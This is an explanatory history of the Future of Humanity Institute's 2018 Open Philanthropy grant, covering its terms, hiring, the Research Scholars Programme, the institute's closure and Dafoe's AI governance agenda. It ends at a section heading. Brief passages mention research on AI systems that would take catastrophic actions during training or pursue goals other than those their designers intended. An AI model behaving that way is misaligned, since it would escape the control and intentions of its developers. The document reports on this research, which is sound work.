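# The Future of Humanity Institute, July to September 2018: the Open Philanthropy Grant

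## What was the Future of Humanity Institute before the grant?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term future and the dangers that might cut it short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years. At the start of 2017, FHI was operating on about £1 million a year.

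Open Philanthropy had already made a first general grant to FHI in March 2017, and had published its reasons for thinking the institute worth supporting, along with its doubts. Those reasons and doubts are also relevant to the much larger grant that followed.

### Origins and research

FHI's initial funding came from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist whose gift to Oxford also created the interdisciplinary school now called the Oxford Martin School. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in 2006, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), when it closed. He recalls that FHI began with a term of only three years, and finds it surprising that it began at all. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. For the first few years it employed three salaried researchers besides Bostrom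 and shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford group.

A shortage of money shaped what these people worked on. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of using technology to improve human capacities, which ran from 2006 to 2008. The staff wrote what the grant required and tried to keep some time free for the questions they cared about more. Outside members of the faculty sat on the panels that appointed researchers, which gave FHI another reason to favour work that other academics would recognise. Sandberg warns that his history is one insider's view. But he also quotes an online comment, written while FHI still had this problem, that blames its scattered research on a lack of unrestricted funds: "we have to chase academic funding pots".

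FHI's funding was modest. The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and a second programme there, on future technology, brought in another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether insurers create a new danger when they all rely on the same few models of catastrophe. Sandberg puts FHI's funding for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100%, so they must leave out the research grants that FHI won in 2015: $1.8 million for its researchers from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, and €2 million from the European Research Council.

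Work on human enhancement wound down from about 2010, and existential risk replaced it as the institute's subject, meaning the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. Bostrom had begun a book on the topic in 2009. The chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines much more capable than people. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers while Bostrom was writing it, and Sandberg dates the rise in the institute's funding to the book's success.

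The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists four areas of research. Macrostrategy, the most speculative of them, was the study of which considerations matter most for the long-run future, and therefore what people should work on now. That spring, Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in a paper that advanced civilisations might postpone their computing until the universe is much colder, when the same energy would allow up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computation.

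Researchers in AI safety looked for computer-science techniques to make artificial systems safer. Owain Evans and colleagues, for instance, had a human step in during a learning program's training to stop it from taking catastrophic actions. Without this, the program would learn to avoid such actions by taking them. Researchers in AI strategy studied how geopolitics, forms of government and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. In biorisk, the fourth area, the institute worked with other institutions around the world to reduce the danger from especially harmful pathogens.

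In FHI's most widely noticed paper of 2017, Katja Grace, Evans and their co-authors surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about when they expected machines to reach human performance. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years, though FHI cautioned that expert surveys are not necessarily accurate forecasts. Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, ranked the paper the sixteenth most discussed of the year in any field.

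### How a recommended grant reaches an Oxford institute

Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" grants because the money for many of them belongs to someone else, often Good Ventures, a foundation that dates from 2011. Open Philanthropy investigates possible recipients, decides what to support and publishes its reasoning. The two are separate bodies, and Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in 2017, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. The March 2017 grant to FHI is also listed on Good Ventures' site, under *Future of Humanity Institute*, with the same amount and purpose.

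After a funder awarded FHI a grant, the money still had to pass through the university. FHI's funds sat in an account within the Philosophy Faculty, and the university had to approve a grant before the Faculty could release it. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach that account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators jokingly named a unit of work after the episode: one "Oxford" was the effort of reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg gives no date for the episode and was hardly neutral about the Faculty, but his account suggests that FHI could not always use a grant as soon as it was awarded.

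### The grant of March 2017

Open Philanthropy first supported FHI by recommending a grant of £88,922 ($115,652) to hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology, dates this grant to September 2016, a month after Millett joined. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) that it considered the money part of a larger grant, which came later only for logistical reasons.

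The larger grant was £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the exchange rate of the time) in general support, which FHI could use as it chose. This grant and Millett's totalled £1,709,374, and FHI staff announced the two as a £1.7 million grant.

When Open Philanthropy (2017) published the award, it reported that FHI's revenue and spending were each around £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants, which are irregular and hard to predict. The other funders were the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. FHI held about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough to cover roughly four months of spending.

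FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into those reserves, bringing them to £1.327 million, and to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff. The argument for larger reserves was that an institute that depends on research grants can often offer a post only on condition that a grant application succeeds, and good candidates may not wait. It also loses people when one grant ends before the next begins. With reserves to cover a little over a year's costs, FHI could make firm offers and promise existing staff that their pay would continue between grants.

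Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had been a research fellow at FHI (from June 2013 to November 2014, according to Timelines). He could therefore judge the people there first-hand, but not as an outsider. FHI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before it was published.

Beckstead's case for the grant began with Bostrom, whom he thought a particularly original and insightful thinker on AI, global catastrophic risks (risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide) and technology strategy. He considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant product and the best strategic analysis yet of the risks from advanced AI. One key potential benefit of the grant, in his view, was that it might increase Bostrom's output. He also praised the other researchers for their breadth, their philosophical sophistication and values close to those of effective altruism,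 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. FHI was working on technical safety research with Google DeepMind, which mattered because DeepMind was one of the leading developers of AI. The institute could use money immediately, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reservations about FHI weakened the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy had the impression that FHI's junior researchers received little attention from a senior scientist of the kind who normally leads a laboratory. Independence has advantages, but the funder suspected that these researchers would choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more guidance. This concern applied directly to the part of the grant that paid for new junior staff.

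FHI also seemed to depend on Bostrom for a substantial fraction of its most important work. His own research already had funding, and he spent relatively little time guiding others. Open Philanthropy concluded that the effect of extra money might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget could bring much less than twice the benefit. It added that Bostrom divided his time this way deliberately, and that doing so was not necessarily unreasonable. His existing funding is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase his output. If Bostrom's research was already paid for, more money could help it only indirectly, for example by relieving him of fundraising or administration, and the published case does not explain how that would happen.

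The last two doubts were about experience. FHI had done relatively little policy analysis or advocacy. Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could reduce its credibility with specialists or lead it to miss important points. The funder was more hopeful about the technical gap, because Millett's appointment added some of the missing biology expertise and several other recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning.

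Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whom FHI had hired and what they had produced, whether the reserves had proved useful, how the work with industrial AI laboratories was going, and whether FHI had won other grants.

### The year after

FHI was growing before the grant arrived, and it continued to grow afterwards. Its research and operations teams had expanded by a third during 2016, according to its annual review. By the middle of 2017 it had secured 50% more office space, to share with a proposed institute for effective altruism, and expected to spend about £1.3 million over the year. At that rate the enlarged reserve would cover almost exactly twelve months. FHI described its finances as healthy and said that if it made three more hires and then stopped growing, existing funds and pledged income would last until early 2020. It was therefore in no danger of running out of money when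 the 2018 awards came. FHI said it wanted more funding mainly to add researchers in machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy.

Some of FHI's work that year related to the funder's doubts, whether or not those doubts prompted it. Millett and other FHI researchers published three papers in the journal *Health Security*. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy, spoke to a parliamentary group on AI in September, and FHI sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee on the subject. On guidance of junior staff, FHI's autumn update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) mentions that Owen Cotton-Barratt was working on plans for researcher training. The Research Scholars Programme, a salaried scheme for people early in their careers, opened under his direction in 2018.

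The biggest change was in AI strategy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and assistant professor at Yale, took a year's leave to work at FHI, where he organised the strategy team with Carrick Flynn and wrote a research agenda for the field. In the last quarter of 2017 the team became the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) described the program's aim as steering the development of AI "toward the common good" through research and policy work. The program would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on more advanced future systems. It gave FHI a second senior figure with his own team, something Open Philanthropy had found lacking in March. Sandberg records that the program later became FHI's largest team.

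Much of this detail comes from FHI's quarterly updates, short reports that it posted on its website. The fuller ones gave each staff member a paragraph on papers, talks and plans, and listed arrivals, departures, vacancies and sometimes a note on funding. The updates are good evidence of who was there and what they were doing, but weaker evidence of FHI's influence, since FHI was describing itself to its supporters. In the autumn 2017 update, for example, FHI credited its advice when reporting that Finland's president had raised biological risks at the United Nations, but gave no further evidence of how much the advice mattered.

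No such update has come to light for July to September 2018. The closest substitutes are two issues of a monthly bulletin for the effective altruism movement, each with a few sentences on FHI. The *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* (2018) reports on applications to the Research Scholars Programme, and the *EA Newsletter October 4, 2018* (2018) covers new staff and the money from Open Philanthropy. Neither issue matches the quarter exactly, and an item's appearance in one shows only that the event had happened by then. Open Philanthropy's grant page and the university's announcement give the terms of the awards. Dafoe (2018) dates the first draft of the research agenda, *AI Governance*, to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018.

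## How much did Open Philanthropy give, for what, and on what conditions?

Open Philanthropy's July 2018 awards to FHI were worth up to £13.4 million. It promised about £6 million immediately and made the rest depend on whether FHI managed to hire. By January 2021 it had committed $12,250,810, roughly 70% of the maximum after conversion to pounds.

### Purposes and terms

The awards supported work on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and on macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy described them in three short paragraphs on its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. The largest parts of the package paid for FHI to recruit for an education and training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, and to attract and keep researchers in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. Open Philanthropy did not publish the size of each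 part, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was for AI and how much for biosecurity.

The Future of Humanity Institute said in its own announcement that the money would cover the costs of the Research Scholars Programme until 2021 and fully fund the studies of up to eight graduate students. FHI also listed technical AI safety among the fields that would benefit.

These terms were much tighter than those of the 2017 general grant. Some of that grant had already helped pay for the Governance of AI Program.

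Open Philanthropy described the part it had not yet promised as "conditional on successful hiring", and FHI used nearly the same words. The Oxford Martin School wrote instead that the further funds were "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", which would mean that FHI already had the money and had to spend it on recruitment, rather than that Open Philanthropy would keep it until FHI had found someone. Open Philanthropy's wording is the better guide, because it set the condition and because the committed total rose in steps over the next two and a half years. None of the announcements gives the number of posts, a deadline or a definition of successful hiring.

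The arrangement let FHI recruit knowing that a funder was ready to pay for the people it found, which eased its old problem of hiring on uncertain research grants. It also reduced Open Philanthropy's risk if FHI could not grow as fast as planned. But the condition was a limited safeguard, because it depended on whether FHI filled its posts, not on whether the new people did valuable work.

The choice of what to fund also fits two of the doubts from 2017, about guidance for junior researchers and dependence on Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy paid for a training programme led by an experienced researcher, and for governance and biosecurity teams that people other than Bostrom could lead. Open Philanthropy did not draw this connection publicly, and FHI may simply have asked for these things.

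### The published figures

The amounts in circulation differ, partly because the commitment grew and partly because some sources use pounds and others dollars.

| Source | Date | Ceiling (the most FHI could receive) | Committed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's early announcement | By 6 September 2018 | Not given | $7,941,372 |
| Oxford Martin School | 10 October 2018 | £13.3 million | £6 million |
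| Good Ventures | Last updated September 2019 | £13,328,434 | $12,066,809.93 |
| Open Philanthropy | Last updated January 2021 | £13,428,434 | $12,250,810 |

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the $7,941,372 of early September is about £6.1 million. It is therefore almost certainly the same money as the £6 million that Oxford announced a month later, and adding the two would count it twice. The assumed rate is close to the one in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — D.Phil Support for Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, which records a £20,000 gift in October 2018 as $26,086.

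The two exact ceilings differ by a single digit, which amounts to £100,000. Oxford's rounded figure of £13.3 million matches the lower one. Either ceiling could contain a typing error, or the funder could have changed the maximum, and the update dates do not show which. The difference is less than 1% and does not affect the calculations below.

Spread evenly over three years, the maximum grant is about £4.5 million a year, roughly four and a half times FHI's annual budget at the start of 2017. The £6 million up front was 45% of the maximum. Over the same three years, that part alone came to £2 million a year, twice the earlier budget.

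The awards gave FHI far more money for the subjects it considered most important, but they also made much of its future depend on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it. If FHI's income from other funders had stayed near £1 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have supplied two thirds of its money before FHI had met any condition on hiring.

Open Philanthropy ultimately committed $12,250,810, against a maximum of £13,428,434. At $1.30 to the pound, the committed amount is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum. Some of the commitments came later, at other exchange rates, but this changes the share only modestly. Converting the whole sum at $1.22, the rate for a later grant in May 2020, gives 75%, and converting it at $1.33 gives 69%. Around £4 million of the package therefore seems never to have been firmly promised.

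Nearly all the growth in the commitment came in the first year or so. It rose by about $4.1 million between early September 2018 and the Good Ventures update of September 2019. Open Philanthropy recorded two more changes, in December 2020 and January 2021, but its final total is only $184,000 higher. If the Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy pages were both accurate when last updated, most of the hiring that released money had happened, or at least had Open Philanthropy's agreement, by the autumn of 2019. FHI may have found fewer suitable people after that, and a hiring freeze came later. Open Philanthropy had also begun to support some of the same activities through new grants.

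Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI had separate funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale for this work, totalling $299,320. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. A further gift of £323,646 ($429,769.52) went to the University of Oxford for research that Dafoe would lead at FHI. Nick Beckstead investigated this gift and the July 2018 awards. Open Philanthropy recorded the Oxford gift under the university's name, so it is not part of the $12,250,810.

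### The case made in public

Open Philanthropy explained the 2018 awards much more briefly than its 2017 grant, which was about an eighth of their maximum size. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists FHI's income and reserves, the arguments for the grant, four reservations about the institute and six questions to ask later. The 2018 page has a description of the awards, a reference to the earlier grants and a list of dates on which the amount changed. It has no budget, no reservations and no answers to the 2017 questions. Beckstead reviewed the page but did not write it, and FHI's staff also reviewed it.

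The write-up's brevity mattered to other donors, who might have wanted to know whether FHI still needed their money. An outside reviewer who compared AI safety organisations in December 2018 found the write-up even more minimal than the previous one and unlikely to help donors much. The reviewer admired several of FHI's papers but thought that talent limited the institute more than money did, which weakened the case for giving to it. The terms of the awards support that view, because Open Philanthropy had set aside millions of pounds that FHI could get only if it found people to hire.

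The page's brevity is partly justified, because the awards renewed support for an institute that Open Philanthropy had assessed at length sixteen months before, with the same investigator, and much of the earlier case still applied. But that case was for a year's reserves and a few junior posts, so it does not explain why FHI could make good use of several times its former budget, which was the new question in 2018.

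Beckstead gave his reasons in a short statement for FHI's announcement. He credited the institute with major contributions to the study of risks from advanced AI and of other issues in humanity's long-term future. He hoped that the money would expand this work and allow "a range of talented new people to enter the field". The second hope explains much of the package, since FHI was to train researchers as well as produce research, and some of them would presumably go on to work elsewhere. On this view, the value of the awards would depend partly on those researchers' later careers, which a count of FHI's papers would not measure.

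To explain the donation, Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the money "a nice apple specifically for the foal". He meant that technology already attracts plenty of investment, while few people pay for research into how to use it wisely. FHI also pointed to its record, saying that its researchers had originated or helped to pioneer many ideas, including existential risk, the analysis of superintelligence and the simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. That record is more the researchers' than the institute's, since Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003, two years before FHI existed. It is good evidence that FHI had attracted original people, but weaker evidence that a much larger FHI would be equally original.

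Open Philanthropy acknowledged the limits of its own judgment in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, though not on its FHI page. It had found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism movement, and particularly hard to understand them well enough to provide sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also believed that individual donors sometimes imagined its investigations to be deeper than they were. It did not name FHI there, but it went on to use the committee for FHI's grants, so the remarks very probably apply. They are a reason not to treat the size of the 2018 awards as proof of an equally thorough investigation.

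### The grants of 2020 and 2021

Open Philanthropy created the committee in response to these difficulties. For the 2018 awards it had relied on a single investigator, Beckstead. The committee, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers, read material from the organisations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the grants. It preferred averaging to a majority vote or a consensus because averaging left room for individual judgment. It hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic and the grantees more accountable.

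FHI's first grant under this system for its own posts came in February 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for students taking a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* describes two grants in May, totalling £1,298,023 ($1,586,224), to hire future members of that programme. Both times, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, and that the committee's "aggregated judgments" had set the final figure. The 2018 page contains almost no reasoning, so readers would have to go back to 2017 to find it.

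In 2021 the committee set a larger grant of $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, which Open Philanthropy linked to its aim of having more people research humanity's long-run future. Together the 2020 and 2021 training grants came to about $5.6 million, which at $1.30 to the pound is slightly more than the part of the 2018 ceiling that Open Philanthropy never committed. Open Philanthropy did not describe these grants as a replacement for that money, but through them it kept funding new researchers at FHI after the 2018 package had almost stopped growing.

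Open Philanthropy also made some smaller grants. One, which Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey* dates to August 2021, gave $30,000 for a survey asking economists how likely it was that global growth would speed up significantly. The committee also settled on $776,271, paid to the university and the Centre for Effective Altruism, for an Oxford office that FHI would share with the Centre and two other organisations. Another $400,000, for FHI's administration and operations, went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, whereas the 2021 training grant had gone through the university. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the different route, but FHI's trouble getting money through Oxford's administration may be why.

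The eight entries on Open Philanthropy's list of grants to FHI, from Piers Millett's biosecurity post to help with administration, total about $20.4 million. The July 2018 awards make up 60% of that total. The list leaves out funding for the shared office and the gifts for Dafoe's research because the formal recipients were other institutions.

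## Whom did FHI recruit, and what became of the new posts?

In the summer of 2018 FHI was hiring for the Research Scholars Programme and looking for managers for both it and the Governance of AI Program. Nine scholars started in October. FHI grew to about 40 staff in the years before the pandemic, but a hiring freeze began in 2020 and the university closed the institute in April 2024.

### Recruitment in the summer of 2018

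FHI began looking for scholars before Open Philanthropy's awards in July. On 16 June the EA Newsletter reported that FHI would advertise the posts that month and hiring would be "a big thrust" in June and July. A year earlier FHI had calculated that it could afford three more hires until early 2020. Nine two-year posts went well beyond that, so FHI probably knew by June that a large grant was likely.

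About 150 people applied. The *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* reports that FHI was preparing to announce its choices and was advertising for two project managers, one for the scholars and one for the governance team. The *EA Newsletter October 4, 2018* reports three new staff across the two programmes. It doesn't give their names or jobs, but they may well have included the project managers. Rose Hadshar was the scholars' project manager by the summer of 2019. FHI also hoped to open three more operations posts before the end of 2018, including a Head of Operations.

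FHI lost its Director of Research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, at about the same time. He had coordinated recruitment and fundraising as well as research, according to *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, a profile by the Mathematical Ecology Research Group, where he was studying for a DPhil at Oxford. Good Ventures wrote in October 2018 that he had "recently served" as director, so he had left the post by then, though the exact date is uncertain. FHI lost the person who coordinated its recruitment when much of its funding was starting to depend on recruitment. He later went to work for the funder, and Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* lists him as head of its biosecurity programme, where he directs over $200 million in grants.

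The selection committee had not heard of just under half of the new scholars before they applied, one of its members recalled. That member had spoken only once with about half of the rest. One of the first nine scholars had worked for an effective altruist organisation since 2016 but knew none of the other eight even moderately well. This pleasantly surprised the scholar, who thought the movement too insular.

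### How the programme worked

FHI had always had enough applicants, but its staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. Sandberg says FHI started the programme to remedy this. The programme gave promising researchers two years at the institute to learn from the people there and contribute to their work.

FHI's applicant page, *Research Scholars Programme*, describes the programme as something between a research degree, a residency and a fellowship. Scholars had two-year contracts, with salaries that depended on experience. FHI wanted them to learn to choose projects by their likely effects on the long-term future. They did not have to study macrostrategy. Everyone had to do some research, but a scholar could also advise a government, write software or set up an organisation.

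The application tested the same skill. Candidates listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world. They described two projects in more detail, explaining why each mattered, how they would go about it and what worried them most about it. Those who joined did not have to carry out these proposals. Hadshar said that some otherwise good candidates failed because they took too narrow a view of a project's value or sounded too confident that it would work.

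FHI kept adjusting the programme in consultation with the scholars, so the first cohort may not have had everything that later ones did. By its third year the programme offered four optional "project cycles" a year, in which a scholar spent six weeks on one project under a supervisor. A scholar's second year included a larger project of three to six months that was meant to produce something useful. Scholars had most of the week free, but they met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed their progress every quarter with an advisory board they chose themselves.

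Owen Cotton-Barratt, the director, gave his own reasons for the programme in an online question session, *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt 2020). He said that his earlier mentoring of junior researchers had gone well and that the research community had too few mentors. He most wanted to develop people who could work out what to do when the possibilities were endless, and he regarded research as only one use for that ability. He had started without an explicit account of how the programme would do good, but he was fairly sure that something like it would be valuable and expected to find out what worked by trying it.

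A shortage of mentors resembles Open Philanthropy's worry in 2017 about guidance for FHI's junior researchers, though this link is an inference, since neither Cotton-Barratt nor the funder made it. The programme could only partly address that worry, because FHI gave its scholars regular advice but deliberately let them choose their own projects. FHI also warned applicants who wanted detailed management that the programme might not suit them.

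### What the scholars thought of it

*What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020) collects the views of about 11 of the 19 scholars in the first two cohorts. Hadshar ran the programme and was inviting applications for a third cohort. She warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative, and she left out some questions and lightly edited the answers. All this would tend to make the picture more flattering, so the complaints are more credible.

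The scholars most often praised the freedom and the people around them. One called joining the best career decision available at the time, because the programme provided the money, institution and community needed to enter a new field. Another doubted that any other job would have left as much time for their own projects. Several valued the help with their health, habits and plans. One of them said this personal growth was a much greater benefit than any effect on their career or on doing good.

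The same freedom caused most of the difficulties. One scholar, trained in mathematics, had expected to cope well after writing a master's thesis with hardly any supervision. But in mathematics a proof is either valid or not, and the supervisor had chosen the theorem. At FHI this scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often had too little experience or guidance to tell whether a paper was good or the work was going at a reasonable pace. Another scholar described the programme as plenty of freedom with "little guidance or structure". A third wanted more senior colleagues who knew the subject, and felt isolated as one of the few philosophers, even though the institute belonged to a philosophy faculty.

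These complaints show that the guidance problem persisted. FHI had provided people to discuss plans with, but newcomers to a field also need an expert to judge their work. A programme open to every subject could not easily supply one for each scholar. FHI seems to have understood this, since it advised people who already knew what they wanted to study to work with specialists instead, for instance on a PhD.

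### Where the first scholars went

A 2019 FHI job advertisement and a member of the first cohort both put the cohort's size at nine. But FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* counts ten people leaving in the autumn of 2020 and does not explain the difference. Two of the ten kept their plans private.

Three of the other eight took or kept jobs at FHI. Cassidy Nelson was acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team, and Max Daniel became the scholars' project manager. Oxford offered Ondrej Bajgar a DPhil place in autonomous machines, and FHI made him an affiliate. Carina Prunkl moved to the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ashwin Acharya became a research analyst at a centre that studies emerging technology, and Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 from another funder to run a new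 organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

Most of them therefore stayed in or near FHI's fields, as Nick Beckstead had hoped when he spoke of helping new people enter them. Half of the eight kept a formal connection with FHI, so the programme also supplied the institute with staff, though this helped FHI only as long as it could hire them.

FHI also published a list of the scholars' work, chosen to show different kinds of success. Scholars co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), about the danger that a trained AI system might pursue goals other than those its designers intended. During the pandemic, scholars co-wrote a study in *Science* of how well restrictions in 41 countries had reduced the spread of COVID-19, and some advised the Czech and British governments. One scholar's forecasting project became a free public platform, and others taught at summer schools.

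It is harder to say how much of this the programme caused. Cotton-Barratt was looking at what people did afterwards, asking them what they would otherwise have done, and comparing them with people who had narrowly missed joining. He did not plan to publish the results, because with so few scholars it would be hard to protect their privacy. Asked how the programme might turn out to have had no effect, he suggested that the scholars might be doing fairly good work but less than they would have done elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure was surprisingly good for motivation or because the community had become too inward-looking. One scholar had already noticed giving fewer talks and attending fewer conferences than in a previous job.

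### The DPhil scholarships

The 2018 awards also paid for up to eight scholarships for students starting a DPhil in the 2019–2020 academic year. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. Applicants first had to win a place in an Oxford department in the usual way, and FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply for funding. The students would therefore have a department and a supervisor in their own subject, which several research scholars had missed.

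The first students were due to arrive in September 2019, together with a second cohort of ten research scholars whom FHI had chosen from about 250 applicants. FHI expected the two groups to more than double the number of junior researchers the programme supported, and advertised for a coordinator to help run it. It is unclear how many of the eight scholarships FHI awarded that year. Over time, its students came from nearly every academic division of the university, and their subjects included law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

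### The hiring freeze and the closure

Sandberg remembers the years just before the pandemic as a high point, with desks "crammed into every conceivable space". In autumn 2020 FHI was choosing a third cohort of scholars and planned to take eight. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that the university stopped FHI from hiring any new staff or scholars late that year. In its closing statement, FHI attributes the freeze to the Faculty of Philosophy and says that it also covered fundraising. But FHI negotiated occasional exceptions, and Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for its early-career programmes in 2021. It is uncertain how many of the eight places FHI filled.

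FHI's reliance on short contracts made a freeze especially damaging. It preferred contracts of two or three years, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but also meant that it would shrink quickly once it could not replace the people who left. The governance team became an independent organisation in 2021, and by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

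Sandberg writes that much of the money from the 2018 awards remained unspent because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and then imposed the freezes. Meeting the funder's hiring condition therefore depended on the Faculty as well as on FHI's ability to find good people. Slow administration may also help explain why the committed amount had almost stopped growing about a year before the freeze began.

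FHI and the university disagreed about who was to blame for their poor relations. Nick Bostrom called the institute's end "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times quoted. Former staff told Ough that the restrictions were meant to throttle their work, and that things got worse after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. In one case they complained about, a funder offered money to expand FHI's COVID-19 forecasts to the whole world, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

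The university found FHI careless about rules. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the Faculty had to pay the bill for a visitor's SIM card that FHI had bought and forgotten to cancel. These were small matters, but some of FHI's own people thought it had handled the relationship badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Ough points out that the Global Priorities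 Institute, a more conventional research group, had survived in the same Faculty.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its public statement, it thanked FHI for an important contribution and said only that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research.

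## What did FHI publish that summer, and what did Dafoe's agenda propose?

FHI's main publication of the summer was Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, dated 27 August 2018. In its 53 pages, Dafoe set out the questions he thought people needed to answer before anyone built AI powerful enough to transform wealth or power across the world. FHI researchers also co-wrote a paper on the possible futures of civilisation and posted shorter arguments about AI safety.

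### The problem of governing AI

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. He uses "advanced AI" to mean systems much more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, though they need not match people at everything. In a 2022 handbook chapter, he defined AI governance more broadly, as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI of any kind, and the work of improving them.

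The agenda separates governance from AI safety, although both have the same aim. Safety researchers study how to build a system that behaves well, while governance researchers study the people and organisations around it, including whether its builders have the incentives, time, training and support to act for the benefit of humanity. If a laboratory knows how to make its system safe but skips the work because a rival is about to launch, that is a governance failure under Dafoe's division.

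How much governance the world needs depends partly on how much safety precautions cost. If they add between 1% and 10% to the cost of a system, and a slightly better system brings little extra reward, ordinary rules may be enough. If precautions cost more than the system, or a small lead brings enormous profit or power, developers will be tempted to skip them and governments may need extreme measures. Dafoe does not choose between these estimates, and he lists "we don't know" as one of the possible positions.

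To show why the research is urgent, Dafoe imagines that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. It concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion, military intelligence or AI research itself. It does not know which ability will come first, how several small advances might combine, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or which plan for using the system would be good for the world. The laboratory and governments would need advice at once, but two years is very little time to start a field of research and negotiate an international agreement.

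Dafoe calls this scenario "not implausible" but does not claim that it is likely. He cites the survey of AI researchers he had helped conduct, in which the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo people at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. Even if these figures are imprecise, the case for preparing early holds as long as there is a real chance that the laboratory's problem will arise before anyone has worked on it.

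### Four routes to catastrophe

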